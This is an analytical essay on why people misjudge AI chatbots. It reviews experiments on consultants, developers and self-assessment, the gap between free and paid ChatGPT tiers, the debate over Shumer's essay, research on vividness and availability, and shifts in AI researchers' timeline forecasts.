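About half of the consultants, 385 people, developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 smaller tasks, from brainstorming to writing a press release. The researchers had checked in advance that GPT-4 was useful for this kind of work. Consultants who had access to GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 30% better.

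The other 373 had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed the task so that the spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion when given the instructions and the files.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and an overview of prompting |
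|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time (minutes) | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants in the two groups with GPT-4 were, taken together, 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. Like a client, the graders did not know the right answer, and they rated the arguments of consultants with GPT-4 as more coherent even when the recommendation was wrong.

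Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) puts the failure down to over-reliance on the AI, not ignorance of the task. The control group supports the second part, since it shows that consultants could solve the case. But most of those with GPT-4 still got it right. A rough calculation suggests how many followed the model. If everyone who followed it was wrong and everyone else did as well as the control group, the share $f$ who followed it satisfies

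$$(1-f)\times 84.5\% = 70.6\% \quad\Rightarrow\quad f\approx 16\%$$

For the group with the prompting overview, the same calculation gives 29%. So the result could mean that only a minority adopted the model's conclusion. It could also have other explanations, such as many consultants working slightly less carefully because they had help.

The experiment measured the joint result of consultants working with GPT-4, not what anyone believed about that result. Consultants who followed GPT-4 may have overestimated it, or they may have had doubts but skipped checking to save effort. Controlling for earlier ChatGPT use did not change the size of the loss, but that doesn't show whether the loss was smaller for frequent users than for beginners.

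Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested only one case of this type and chose it because GPT-4 would struggle with it, so the 19-point drop does not estimate how much AI lowers consultants' accuracy in general. A current model might well solve the case. It is less likely that consultants can now tell from the look of a task whether the model will get it right, since both assignments in the study resembled the firm's normal work.

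### Developers and the time they saved

Programmers who use AI every day have far more practice than those consultants had in 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed its two experiments with experienced developers who maintain open-source software, which anyone can use and modify (METR, 2026). The developers listed tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

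In the first experiment, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers nevertheless thought AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*). Their error was about what they and the AI achieved together. A developer can see how long a task took with AI but has to imagine how long it would have taken without it.

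A second experiment began in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, though the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the experiment. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours. The experiment therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks developers probably gained more from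 AI in early 2026 than in early 2025.

The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, so a developer who feels faster today may be right. But even experts working on projects they know well can strongly feel that they are faster and be wrong. METR still describes developers' own estimates of large gains as potentially "quite unreliable".

Something similar happens with tasks that take seconds. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people said they would use AI for 33% of a set of simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming the colour that white and black make. When people had the option, they used it for 47%. The researchers found no evidence that it saved them time or effort, though this does not prove there was no saving.

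### Rating work done with ChatGPT

Those developers and the people doing simple sums misjudged speed and effort. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* whether people know how accurate their work is after using AI. In the first of two experiments, 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises a study in which participants scored about three points above the norm for the test but overestimated their scores by about four points. A second experiment with 452 people gave similar results. The researchers promised extra pay for accurate estimates, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

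The researchers call this self-assessment, but participants were misjudging a joint result, because ChatGPT had helped produce the answers. Someone who overestimates such a score may be overrating ChatGPT or their own ability to catch its mistakes, and the total score doesn't separate the two.

Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, describes AI as distorting people's ability to judge their performance. Users' overestimates of their own performance are not enough to show this, because people often overrate themselves on such tests without AI help. Better evidence is that the Dunning–Kruger effect, the usual tendency of the weakest performers to overrate themselves most, shrank or disappeared among people who used ChatGPT.

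*Beyond the Steeper Curve* suggests that people using AI can no longer judge their own competence from the quality of their output, because a beginner can produce work that looks like an expert's. A simpler statistical reason may also be that ChatGPT brings everyone's scores closer together, which leaves less room for weak and strong performers to differ in how much they misjudge their own scores.

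### Knowing one's own ability

*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) came closest to isolating errors people make about themselves. The researchers showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 of the participants also saw an AI's estimate. The AI was an image classifier that guesses age from a face, not a chatbot, so the results apply to chatbots only by analogy.

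Participants knew that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best, and that its stated probabilities were reliable. This accurate description removed much of the uncertainty that chatbot users have about their tool. But participants lacked information about their own performance, because they never learned whether their answers were right.

The researchers measured calibration on the photographs without AI by comparing each person's average confidence with their accuracy. About 80% of people were overconfident, and confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 10.6 points.

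The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. People gained more if they were less able to begin with, and also if they were better calibrated. In the main analysis, the gain in percentage points was

$$\text{gain} = 6.16 - 2.16\,a + 1.35\,c$$

where $a$ is ability and $c$ is calibration, each in standard deviations above the average. For people one standard deviation above or below the average on each, this gives:

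| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 7.0 points | 9.7 points |
| High ability | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

Overconfident people lost the most by overruling the AI when it was right, while underconfident people lost the most by deferring to it when it was wrong. Caplin and colleagues estimate that if people's confidence were perfectly calibrated, AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak performers by 61% instead of 34%.

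That estimate assumes that calibration causes the larger gain. The researchers assigned the AI at random, but not calibration, so well-calibrated people may also differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read a percentage. Scores on a short intelligence test did not account for the larger gain.

Even when given an honest description of the AI's accuracy, 68% of the people who used it did worse than they would have by copying its answers. So telling people how good a system is on average would correct the inflated descriptions in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, but it does not ensure that people use the system well.

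### What a user would need in order to learn

People learn from experience only if it tells them when they were wrong. For each of the three errors, a user needs different information:

| To judge | The user must find out |
|---|---|
| The chatbot | Whether its answers to a given kind of question were right, from a source that doesn't depend on the chatbot |
| Themselves | How often they get the same kind of question right without help |
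| The joint result | How good the work was with the chatbot, and how good or quick it would have been without |

It helps users to predict whether an answer will be correct before they check it, because afterwards they can easily believe they had doubts all along. They also need to check many answers of each kind, since a chatbot that gets one in four wrong could plausibly get ten in a row right.

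In the 60-decision delegation experiment, participants saw the outcome of every choice, and most ended up dividing the work between people and AI in the best way. Observations by METR and by Seymour and colleagues suggest that ordinary use rarely provides such feedback, though neither group counted how often it does. Some of METR's developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they gave up the only direct comparison that could show whether it saved them time. Seymour's participants checked facts when the consequences mattered, but often with the same kind of web search that Copilot had used to write the answer. If the search leads to the same bad source, the check confirms the mistake.

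Feedback that reveals only some errors can be worse than it appears. Suppose a chatbot is right a share $p$ of the time and the user fails to notice a share $m$ of its mistakes. If they count every unnoticed mistake as a success, the chatbot's apparent success rate is

$$p + (1-p)\,m$$

A chatbot that is right 80% of the time will seem right 90% of the time to someone who misses half of its errors. Longer use doesn't correct this overestimate, and the user will be more certain of it after a thousand answers than after ten.

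Some tasks give users good feedback. Users soon discover a wrong answer when a program crashes or a train doesn't exist, but they may never find out that advice on a cover letter was bad. Practice should therefore teach people more about a chatbot's limits in some areas than in others, and a user who has learned to trust it about trains may also trust its advice on cover letters.

### Training people to judge better

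If ordinary use teaches people little, courses or built-in prompts might do better. Few trials have tested whether training makes people's beliefs more accurate, as opposed to changing their attitudes or habits. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) measured accuracy in a trial with 704 people. One group had no AI, one had only an AI assistant, and three had the assistant plus feedback about their own thinking, a reward for effort, or both. Participants predicted their score on a six-question final test and gave their confidence in their answers.

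| | No AI | Assistant only | Assistant and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual minus predicted score (questions) | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The feedback made people hand less over to the assistant, but it did not significantly improve their predictions of their score. Those predictions had little room to improve, since people with only the assistant were already within about half a question of their actual score on average. The five groups also did not differ significantly in how well they could tell their own right answers from their wrong ones.

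People in this trial underestimated their scores, whereas Fernandes's participants overestimated theirs. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests were different, but they are a reason not to assume that AI always makes people overrate themselves. The trial examined how people judge their own performance, so it doesn't show whether similar feedback would help them judge a chatbot.

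Evidence on AI literacy courses is mixed and mostly about behaviour. Students can learn to ask a chatbot more questions without learning which of its answers are wrong. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that one course improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 preprint titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*.

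In the law-school experiments, people who scored higher on AI literacy were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that such literacy may be too technical to help people work with AI. The link is a correlation, so it doesn't show that an AI literacy course would make people's judgement less accurate.

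The consultants' experiment gives similar reason for caution, and there the researchers randomly assigned who received the prompting overview. The overview slightly improved the quality of work on the shoe tasks. On the brand case, the share of correct answers was 10.6 percentage points lower among those who received it than among those who had GPT-4 alone, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The overview taught people to use the model effectively, which doesn't help when they should distrust it.

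Training aimed at calibration has worked better outside chatbots. Caplin and colleagues cite several studies in which it succeeded, including one on courses of less than an hour. Another, Haddara and Rahnev's *The impact of feedback on perceptual decision-making and metacognition* (2022), reports that feedback reduced bias but did not change sensitivity, the ability to tell one case from another. If the same holds for chatbots, training could teach overconfident users to trust all answers a little less without helping them know which ones to check.

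## How the version people try shapes what they believe

Even with perfect feedback, users learn only about the version of the chatbot they are using. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, argued that this leads many people to underestimate AI. In a post that Thread Reader reproduces, he wrote that many people had tried free ChatGPT at some point in the previous year, laughed at its odd mistakes, and let it influence their views on AI too much. People who paid for the latest coding agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, were astonished by them, he said.

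This argument holds only if most people use free versions and those versions are weaker than the best systems or lack their tools. People must also judge AI in general by what they saw, and seldom test it again. Karpathy gives no data for any of this and relies on the reactions he saw in his social media feed.

### How many people pay

About 3% of US households paid for an AI service in February 2026, according to Bank of America Institute figures in KBIA's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* The number of paying households had grown by about 10% in a year. The share among chatbot users must be higher, since about half of American adults don't use chatbots. If half of households used them, about 6% of those would be paying.

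Figures for users are similar to those for households. KBIA puts OpenAI's subscribers at about 50 million in mid-2026, and OKDIARIO's *ChatGPT ya está llevando GPT-6 gratis a todos* (2026) cites OpenAI's October figure of more than 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one subscriber for every 24 users. Eadicicco's *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing* reports a June 2025 estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that 3% of AI users paid.

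The 3% household figure comes from the bank's records of customer spending, so it misses people whose employer or university pays. Most people use a free version at home, but more than 3% have tried a paid one.

### What the free version leaves out

Experts disagree about how far the free versions lag behind the paid ones. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, claimed that the gap was more than a year. Among several academics Eadicicco asked that month, Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington compared the free versions to an inexperienced intern and the paid ones to a seasoned intern, while James Landay of Stanford saw no big difference, partly because companies keep moving advanced features into the free tier.

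Free ChatGPT users continued to have less access than subscribers to OpenAI's strongest models in 2026. In the middle of the year, they could send the default model ten messages every five hours before the service moved them to a weaker one. In August OpenAI gave them unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna, which Engadget describes as the smallest model in its family. Only subscribers could use the flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026). Free users began to get GPT-6 Luna on 8 October, about a month after OpenAI released its first GPT-6 models to paying customers.

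OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give most of the details for October. The entry for free use of Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for delegating longer tasks, comes from Engadget's August guide.

| | Free | Plus | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol, or GPT-6 Astra at the highest setting |
| Work and Codex | Limited use | GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra | GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra |
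| "Dots", agents that keep working between chats | No | No | Yes, in some countries |

Even users who look up which model the free tier uses may not find a clear answer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still named GPT-5.6 Luna after the release notes had announced its successor. The paid offering has also changed, with GPT-6.2 Sol reaching ChatGPT's chat tab on 23 November, according to MacRumors (2026).

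For everyday questions, the gap between the free and paid versions can be too small to notice. OpenAI's own test of its August models used financial, medical and legal questions. Answers with a factual error were 62% rarer with the free Luna and 68% rarer with the paid Sol than with the outgoing GPT-5.5 Instant, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). If the old model made an error in 10% of its answers, Luna would make one in 3.8% and Sol in 3.2%. A session of ten questions would then contain no errors 68% of the time with Luna and 72% with Sol, so a user who tried both would learn almost nothing about which was better. The test did not cover long tasks, where the free version's limits on agents matter most.

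ChatGPT's voice mode lagged much further behind. In April, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that it ran on a much older and weaker model, although people could easily assume that the AI they talk to is the smartest one. Voice mode gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, which suggested a model from the time of GPT-4o. A chatbot's statements about itself are weak evidence, but Karpathy also described voice mode as free and "slightly orphaned".

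Since 9 September, voice mode has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions, depending on the user's plan (OpenAI, 2026). But it does not always do so, as the "seventeen" video showed that month.

### From one chatbot to AI in general

There is only indirect evidence that people apply their impressions of one version to AI in general. In the experiment with the fictitious model Theta, a few tasks changed participants' view of language models in general, but the researchers did not ask participants what they expected of a better model. Vafa and colleagues measured only how people generalise from one question to another for the same model.

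Language may make the mistake easier. Eadicicco suggests that people disagree about AI partly because they use different kinds of it under the same name. Karpathy passes on a similar explanation, which someone suggested to him, for the excitement over OpenClaw, which runs AI agents and became popular early in 2026. On this account, many non-technical people had known AI only as the ChatGPT website, and OpenClaw first showed them what the latest agents could do.

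People seem able to distinguish between versions when told which one they have. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, a page with a model's name and scores changed what participants expected of it. Chatbot services often provide less information. Google's Gemini, for example, automatically switches to a lighter model when a user reaches a cap, according to 9to5Google. A user who doesn't notice the switch may blame the better model for the lighter one's mistakes.

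### Whether people try again

In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) concedes that people who found ChatGPT unimpressive in 2023 or early 2024 were right at the time, but he thinks they are wrong to judge AI by that experience now. Neither he nor Karpathy offers evidence of how many people do this.

Regular users get new models automatically. Someone who used free ChatGPT throughout 2026 received a new default model in August and another in October. According to Pew, a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, so millions of people cannot be basing their impressions only on a version from 2023.

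But people can use a chatbot every day without repeating the task it once failed. If a user has a chance $r$ of retrying that task in any given month, the chance that they still haven't done so after $m$ months is

$$(1-r)^m$$

If each user had a 5% chance per month of retrying a task that had failed, 54% would still not have retried it after a year. Meanwhile, they might have received two or three better models and used each one only for tasks that already worked. The 5% rate is invented, but Dreyfuss and Raux's work gives a reason to expect a low rate, because people who give up on an AI for some kind of task stop seeing results that could change their minds.

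People who don't use chatbots have even fewer chances to notice an improvement. Some of those who told Pew that possible inaccuracy puts them off may be remembering an old version, while others may only have heard about chatbots' mistakes.

### Progress that everyday questions don't show

Karpathy also argues that paying would not by itself correct the impression. Even people who spend $200 a month may miss the recent gains, he writes, because these are "peaky" and concentrated in technical work. Responses to typical requests for information, advice or help with writing have improved less noticeably.

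He gives two reasons. One is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can do the scoring. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A computer can run code against a set of tests or compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, but no such test can establish whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* adds that there were rumours in 2025 of an OpenAI "universal verifier" that would extend the method to all subjects, but nothing concrete had come of them by the time of Karpathy's post.

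Karpathy's other reason is money. Businesses pay well for programming and similar work, so AI companies put most of their effort there.

Automatic checking can't be the whole explanation. A computer can easily check how many objects are in a picture, yet counting was the weakest ability in the visual test that included GPT-6 Astra. Companies may have put less effort into counting, as Karpathy's second reason would suggest. Everyday answers have also improved, if OpenAI's figures on factual errors are right. But users notice that a program can now write a whole app much more readily than they notice a fall in errors from one answer in ten to one in 26.

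Two people with the same subscription can form very different ideas of what AI can do. A programmer may watch an agent reorganise an entire code base in an hour, while someone who asks for recipes may notice only a slight improvement. Each may judge accurately how well AI handles their own tasks but misjudge how well it handles the other person's.

### Unequal use of the same subscription

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) compares how many reasoning tokens users of the $20 Plus plan use. Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text that a model generates while it works out an answer. A user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. OpenAI's own employees average 15 times as many as the typical Plus user.

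The 95th-percentile and median users both had the Plus plan, so a difference in access can't explain the sevenfold gap. OpenAI also looked at people who use ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, at least once a month. Of these, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Most had therefore tried each feature, but it is unclear whether they had used it often enough to learn what it can do.

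OpenAI has an interest in presenting low use as a problem. Its document promotes a programme the company offers to governments, and heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that more use would primarily benefit OpenAI. The article also objects that OpenAI treats heavier use of reasoning as a sign of productivity. A person who asks for short translations uses few reasoning tokens because the task requires few, and may know that the chatbot can do more.

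People also do not always use the controls they have. The Decoder notes that users largely ignored ChatGPT's menu for choosing between models, and doubts that a slider with five reasoning levels will help them much more. A subscriber who uses neither may judge the best available system by its default setting.

### The dispute over Shumer's essay

Shumer's essay made this argument in February 2026, and Pavón says in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that people had read it more than 70 million times. Shumer wrote that he now describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and returns to find the work finished, usually with no flaws. He compared judging AI by free ChatGPT to judging smartphones by a flip phone, and he urged readers to pay $20 a month, select the most capable model and try it on their real work.

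Pavón objected that the evidence was almost entirely personal. Some of the experts Eadicicco consulted doubted that even paid versions could do what Shumer described, especially since he had been vague about the model and the app. He told her that he mainly used GPT-5.3 Codex and that the app was of "medium to high complexity", which is too little detail for anyone to repeat the test. In 2024, AI researchers accused him of exaggerating the performance of his company's model, and he apologised.

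These are good reasons not to rely on his account, but they don't show that free users see everything the paid versions can do. Emily DeJeu of Carnegie Mellon University called it "misguided" to judge AI's abilities from free services alone. In their reply to Shumer, *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) accept that AI can do complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed, but call his essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

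Shumer's essay is weakest where it generalizes from programming to other work. He expects lawyers, accountants and doctors to have the same experience programmers have had, and his main support is the story of a senior lawyer who uses AI for hours every day. Eadicicco quotes Landay's reply that code suits a machine unusually well because the machine can test it, while many jobs have no such structure. Karpathy explains uneven progress in much the same way. Inferring from Shumer's app that AI will do a user's accounts equally well is the same kind of mistake as inferring from a voice-mode blunder that it can't program.

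Shumer's advice to experiment is better than his evidence. A reader who gives a paid model a real contract or a messy spreadsheet will learn something that quick questions would not show. But one impressive result is weak evidence of reliability, and METR's experiments with developers suggest that people can misjudge how much time AI has saved them, even on work they know well.

### When the best results spread furthest

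The opposing argument is that public talk about AI makes people expect too much. *Public beliefs about AI behavior anchor to the right tail of performance* (2026) claims that people base their beliefs on the most impressive current results rather than typical ones, because companies advertise their best results, the media look for what is new, and users share what amazes them. The essay has no data on public beliefs, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text that relies heavily on AI, but its reasoning is still worth considering.

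A simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that one attempt in 100 gives an astonishing result, and that people post half of the astonishing results but only one in 1,000 of the others. The share of astonishing results among the posts is then

$$\frac{0.01\times0.5}{0.01\times0.5+0.99\times0.001}\approx 83\%$$

Someone who only reads posts about chatbots would see mostly impressive results, even if every post were truthful. Many people may be in this position. *Public beliefs about AI behavior anchor to the right tail of performance* cites a Microsoft estimate that only 16.3% of the world's population used generative AI in 2025. It also cites a 2026 evaluation of 14 models by Rabanser and colleagues, in which accuracy improved considerably between generations but consistency barely improved. A spectacular result may therefore be genuine even if an ordinary user could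 not count on getting it.

The essay's claim that failures are too boring to spread is less convincing. The car-wash riddle, the r's in "strawberry" and the "seventeen" video all spread because a chatbot failed at something easy. People seem to share both surprising successes and surprising failures, so those who rely on reports could overestimate or underestimate chatbots depending on which posts they see.

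The two sides can interpret the same event differently, as they do with OpenClaw. The person Karpathy quotes saw it as ordinary people finally encountering the best agents. *Public beliefs about AI behavior anchor to the right tail of performance* attributes the enthusiastic testimonials to the top one per cent of what such agents produce.

Both arguments can also be right, because they concern different beliefs. Someone may underestimate what the best system can do with a long programming task and overestimate how reliably the free version will plan a holiday. Asking people only whether AI is "very capable" would not separate these two errors.

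### Access or the kind of person who pays

Comparing the beliefs of free users and subscribers would not settle how much the version matters, because people choose whether to pay. Let $B_1$ be what a person would believe after using a paid version and $B_0$ what the same person would believe after using a free one. The difference between the two groups' average beliefs is then

$$\underbrace{E[B_1-B_0\mid\text{pays}]}_{\text{effect of access}}+\underbrace{E[B_0\mid\text{pays}]-E[B_0\mid\text{does not pay}]}_{\text{kind of person}}$$

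People who already think highly of AI have more reason to subscribe, and programmers have more reason than most to pay for a coding agent, so subscribers and free users may hold different beliefs for reasons other than the version they use. Suppose subscribers think AI can do 70% of the tasks on a list and free users think it can do 50%. If the subscribers would have said 65% after using only the free version, access to the paid version accounts for five points of the difference, and differences between the two groups of people account for the other 15.

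The payment figures and OpenAI's usage data can't separate these two effects because they don't measure beliefs. The Pew questions on people's confidence in their own use of chatbots and on the pace of AI can't separate them either. A more useful survey would ask people what they think a named version can do on specific tasks, how often they use it, and whether they pay. Researchers could then compare the answers about those tasks with the version's measured success.

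To isolate the effect of access, researchers could randomly give half of a group of free users a paid plan for a month, and ask everyone the same questions about what chatbots can do before and after. If Karpathy is right, the plan alone should do little to change the beliefs of people who keep asking everyday questions. Giving a third group the same plan and a few long technical tasks to try would show whether beliefs depend more on what people do with a chatbot than on which version they have.

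## Vividness, salience and beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive

Someone who watches an AI agent build an app in an afternoon may revise both their view of what AI can do now and their timeline, meaning their belief about when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Nobody can check a ten-year timeline yet, so people base theirs on the evidence they remember and may give too much weight to the most striking events.

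### The availability heuristic

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. A person might estimate the local divorce rate by thinking of divorced acquaintances. This often works because people generally remember common things more easily than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable.

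One experiment tested how fame affects people's judgments of frequency. Participants heard a recorded list of 39 names, containing either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people asked which sex appeared more often, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Another 86 people were asked to write down the names, and they recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

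People can't judge when advanced AI will arrive by counting past cases, because there are none. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge one-off events by imagining how they might come about. If a convincing story comes to mind, the event seems likely, and stories with different endings become harder to imagine. They note that a film in which an accident starts a nuclear war can make such a war seem more likely for a while. They offer this as an everyday observation, not a finding from their ten experiments, which all dealt with things that people can count.

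Availability can also make people expect too little. Tversky and Kahneman cite 1962 research in which flood plain managers seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the worst they needed to worry about. In another of their own experiments, people had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The median guess was 512, or 2,250 when the numbers were in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. People seemed to extrapolate from the first few steps, which gave them little idea of how fast the product grows. Someone who bases a timeline for advanced AI on the first few years of chatbots could similarly underestimate later progress if it speeds up.

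### Whether vivid information persuades

An event may be easy to remember because it is salient or vivid. Salience is how strongly something draws attention compared with its surroundings, so one absurd mistake is salient among fifty good answers. Vividness is a quality of the information itself. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) quotes Nisbett and Ross's (1980) definition of vivid information as emotionally interesting, concrete, easy to picture, and close to the person in time, space or sensation. A video of a robot folding shirts is vivid, whereas a table of test scores may be very salient to people who follow AI closely without being vivid.

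Nisbett and Ross argued that vivid information influences people more than dry, abstract information does. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all".

Blondé and Girandola later combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Each experiment compared a vivid message with a plainer one, such as a photograph with a scientific diagram or a personal story with neutral information. On average, vividness shifted attitudes toward the message's position by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. A shift of 0.31 means the average person who saw the vivid message was more persuaded than about 62% of those who saw the plain one. Without the experiments with the most extreme results, the effects fell to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions.

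Even these figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported a non-significant result without the underlying numbers, and those studies are the most likely to have found little or no effect. They consider publication bias unlikely because their tests for it were not significant, although the results were close to significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions).

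The results also varied widely, and in some experiments the vivid message was less persuasive, perhaps because its details distracted people from the argument. Vividness had larger effects in experiments where people remembered more of the message. It also changed attitudes more when the message prompted favourable thoughts or had a positive topic, and it changed intentions more when it took the form of personal testimony. These patterns come from comparing different experiments, in some cases as few as four, so other differences between the experiments could explain them. Blondé and Girandola also describe a study in which vividness affected judgement only after a delay.

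Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, propose the availability-valence hypothesis to explain the frequent null results. Under this hypothesis, vividness makes related information easier to recall, and its effect on opinion depends on whether that information is favourable. A video of an AI agent might remind one viewer of other successes and another of a chatbot that couldn't count the e's in "seventeen". Their opinions would then move in opposite directions, and the average might not change.

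People may overestimate how much vividness sways them. In two experiments that Blondé and Girandola describe, participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but their attitudes changed no more than other people's. Someone who worries that dramatic demonstrations are misleading the public could likewise be overestimating the effect of vividness.

All of these experiments measured attitudes or intentions, mostly about products and health, and 81% of them used students as participants. They show that vividness can influence people somewhat, but not that it makes people expect advanced AI sooner.

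### How far one result should move a timeline

To say that someone overreacted to an event, one has to know how much it should have changed their mind. That depends on how much more likely the event was if advanced AI is near than if it is not:

$$\frac{P(\text{near}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{not near}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{near})}{P(\text{not near})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{near})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{not near})}$$

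Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that advanced AI will arrive within ten years, and then sees an impressive result. If that result is twice as likely when advanced AI is near as when it is not, the odds double to 2 to 4, and the person should raise their estimate to 33%.

| How many times likelier the result is if advanced AI is near | Belief after seeing it |
|---|---|
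| 1 | 20% |
| 1.2 | 23% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 56% |

A result that a company picked for show is weaker evidence, because the company could probably find something impressive to show whether or not the belief is true. If the likelihood ratio is 1.2, the belief should rise only from 20% to 23%. A person who treats the ratio as 2 ends up at 33%, which is 10 percentage points too high. People can also err in the opposite direction. A person who dismisses a result with a true ratio of 2 stays at 20%, which is 13 points too low.

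Salience can also add to the error when a person sees the same showpiece five times, posted by different people, and counts it as five results. Five separate results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would justify a belief of 38%, but one result seen five times justifies only 23%.

People can also forget to count the times when nothing happens. Suppose a major result has a 60% chance of appearing in a given year if advanced AI is near and a 30% chance if it isn't. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is near should raise that to 33% after a year with such a result and lower it to 12.5% after a year without one. But quiet years aren't salient, so they might shorten their timeline after every big release and never lengthen it in between.

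### Researchers' timelines before and after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was the most prominent event in AI for years, and it fell between two surveys of AI researchers. The research group AI Impacts has run these surveys since 2016. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, without help, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the year by which researchers saw a 50% chance of this:

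| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Change since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2 years earlier |
| 2023 | 2047 | 12 years earlier |
| 2024 | 2042 | 5 years earlier |

The paper on the 2023 survey gives the 2022 figure as 2060, according to a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey*. With either figure, the forecast date barely changed over six years, then shifted by more than a decade in little over a year.

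This pattern looks like an effect of salience. Language models improved greatly between 2016 and 2022, and ChatGPT ran on a refinement of models that researchers could already use, so experts who followed the field closely had less to learn from it than the public did. But OpenAI also released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. Researchers who answered that October had therefore seen new evidence about capability as well as a famous product.

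The surveys also sampled different groups of researchers. According to AI Impacts, the questions in 2022 and 2023 were mostly identical, but the 2022 survey had about 700 participants from two publication venues. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 participants from six venues. Some of the change could therefore come from differences in who answered.

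The wording of AI Impacts' question affects the forecasts even more than the year of the survey. In 2023, the 50% date was 2047 when the survey asked when machines could do every task, but 2116, 69 years later, when it asked when they could fully automate every occupation. In the 2024 survey the gap was still 56 years. Researchers with a settled timeline in mind would not give such different answers to such similar questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this sensitivity to framing among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that these surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about the field.

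The headline years also depend on statistical choices. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement.

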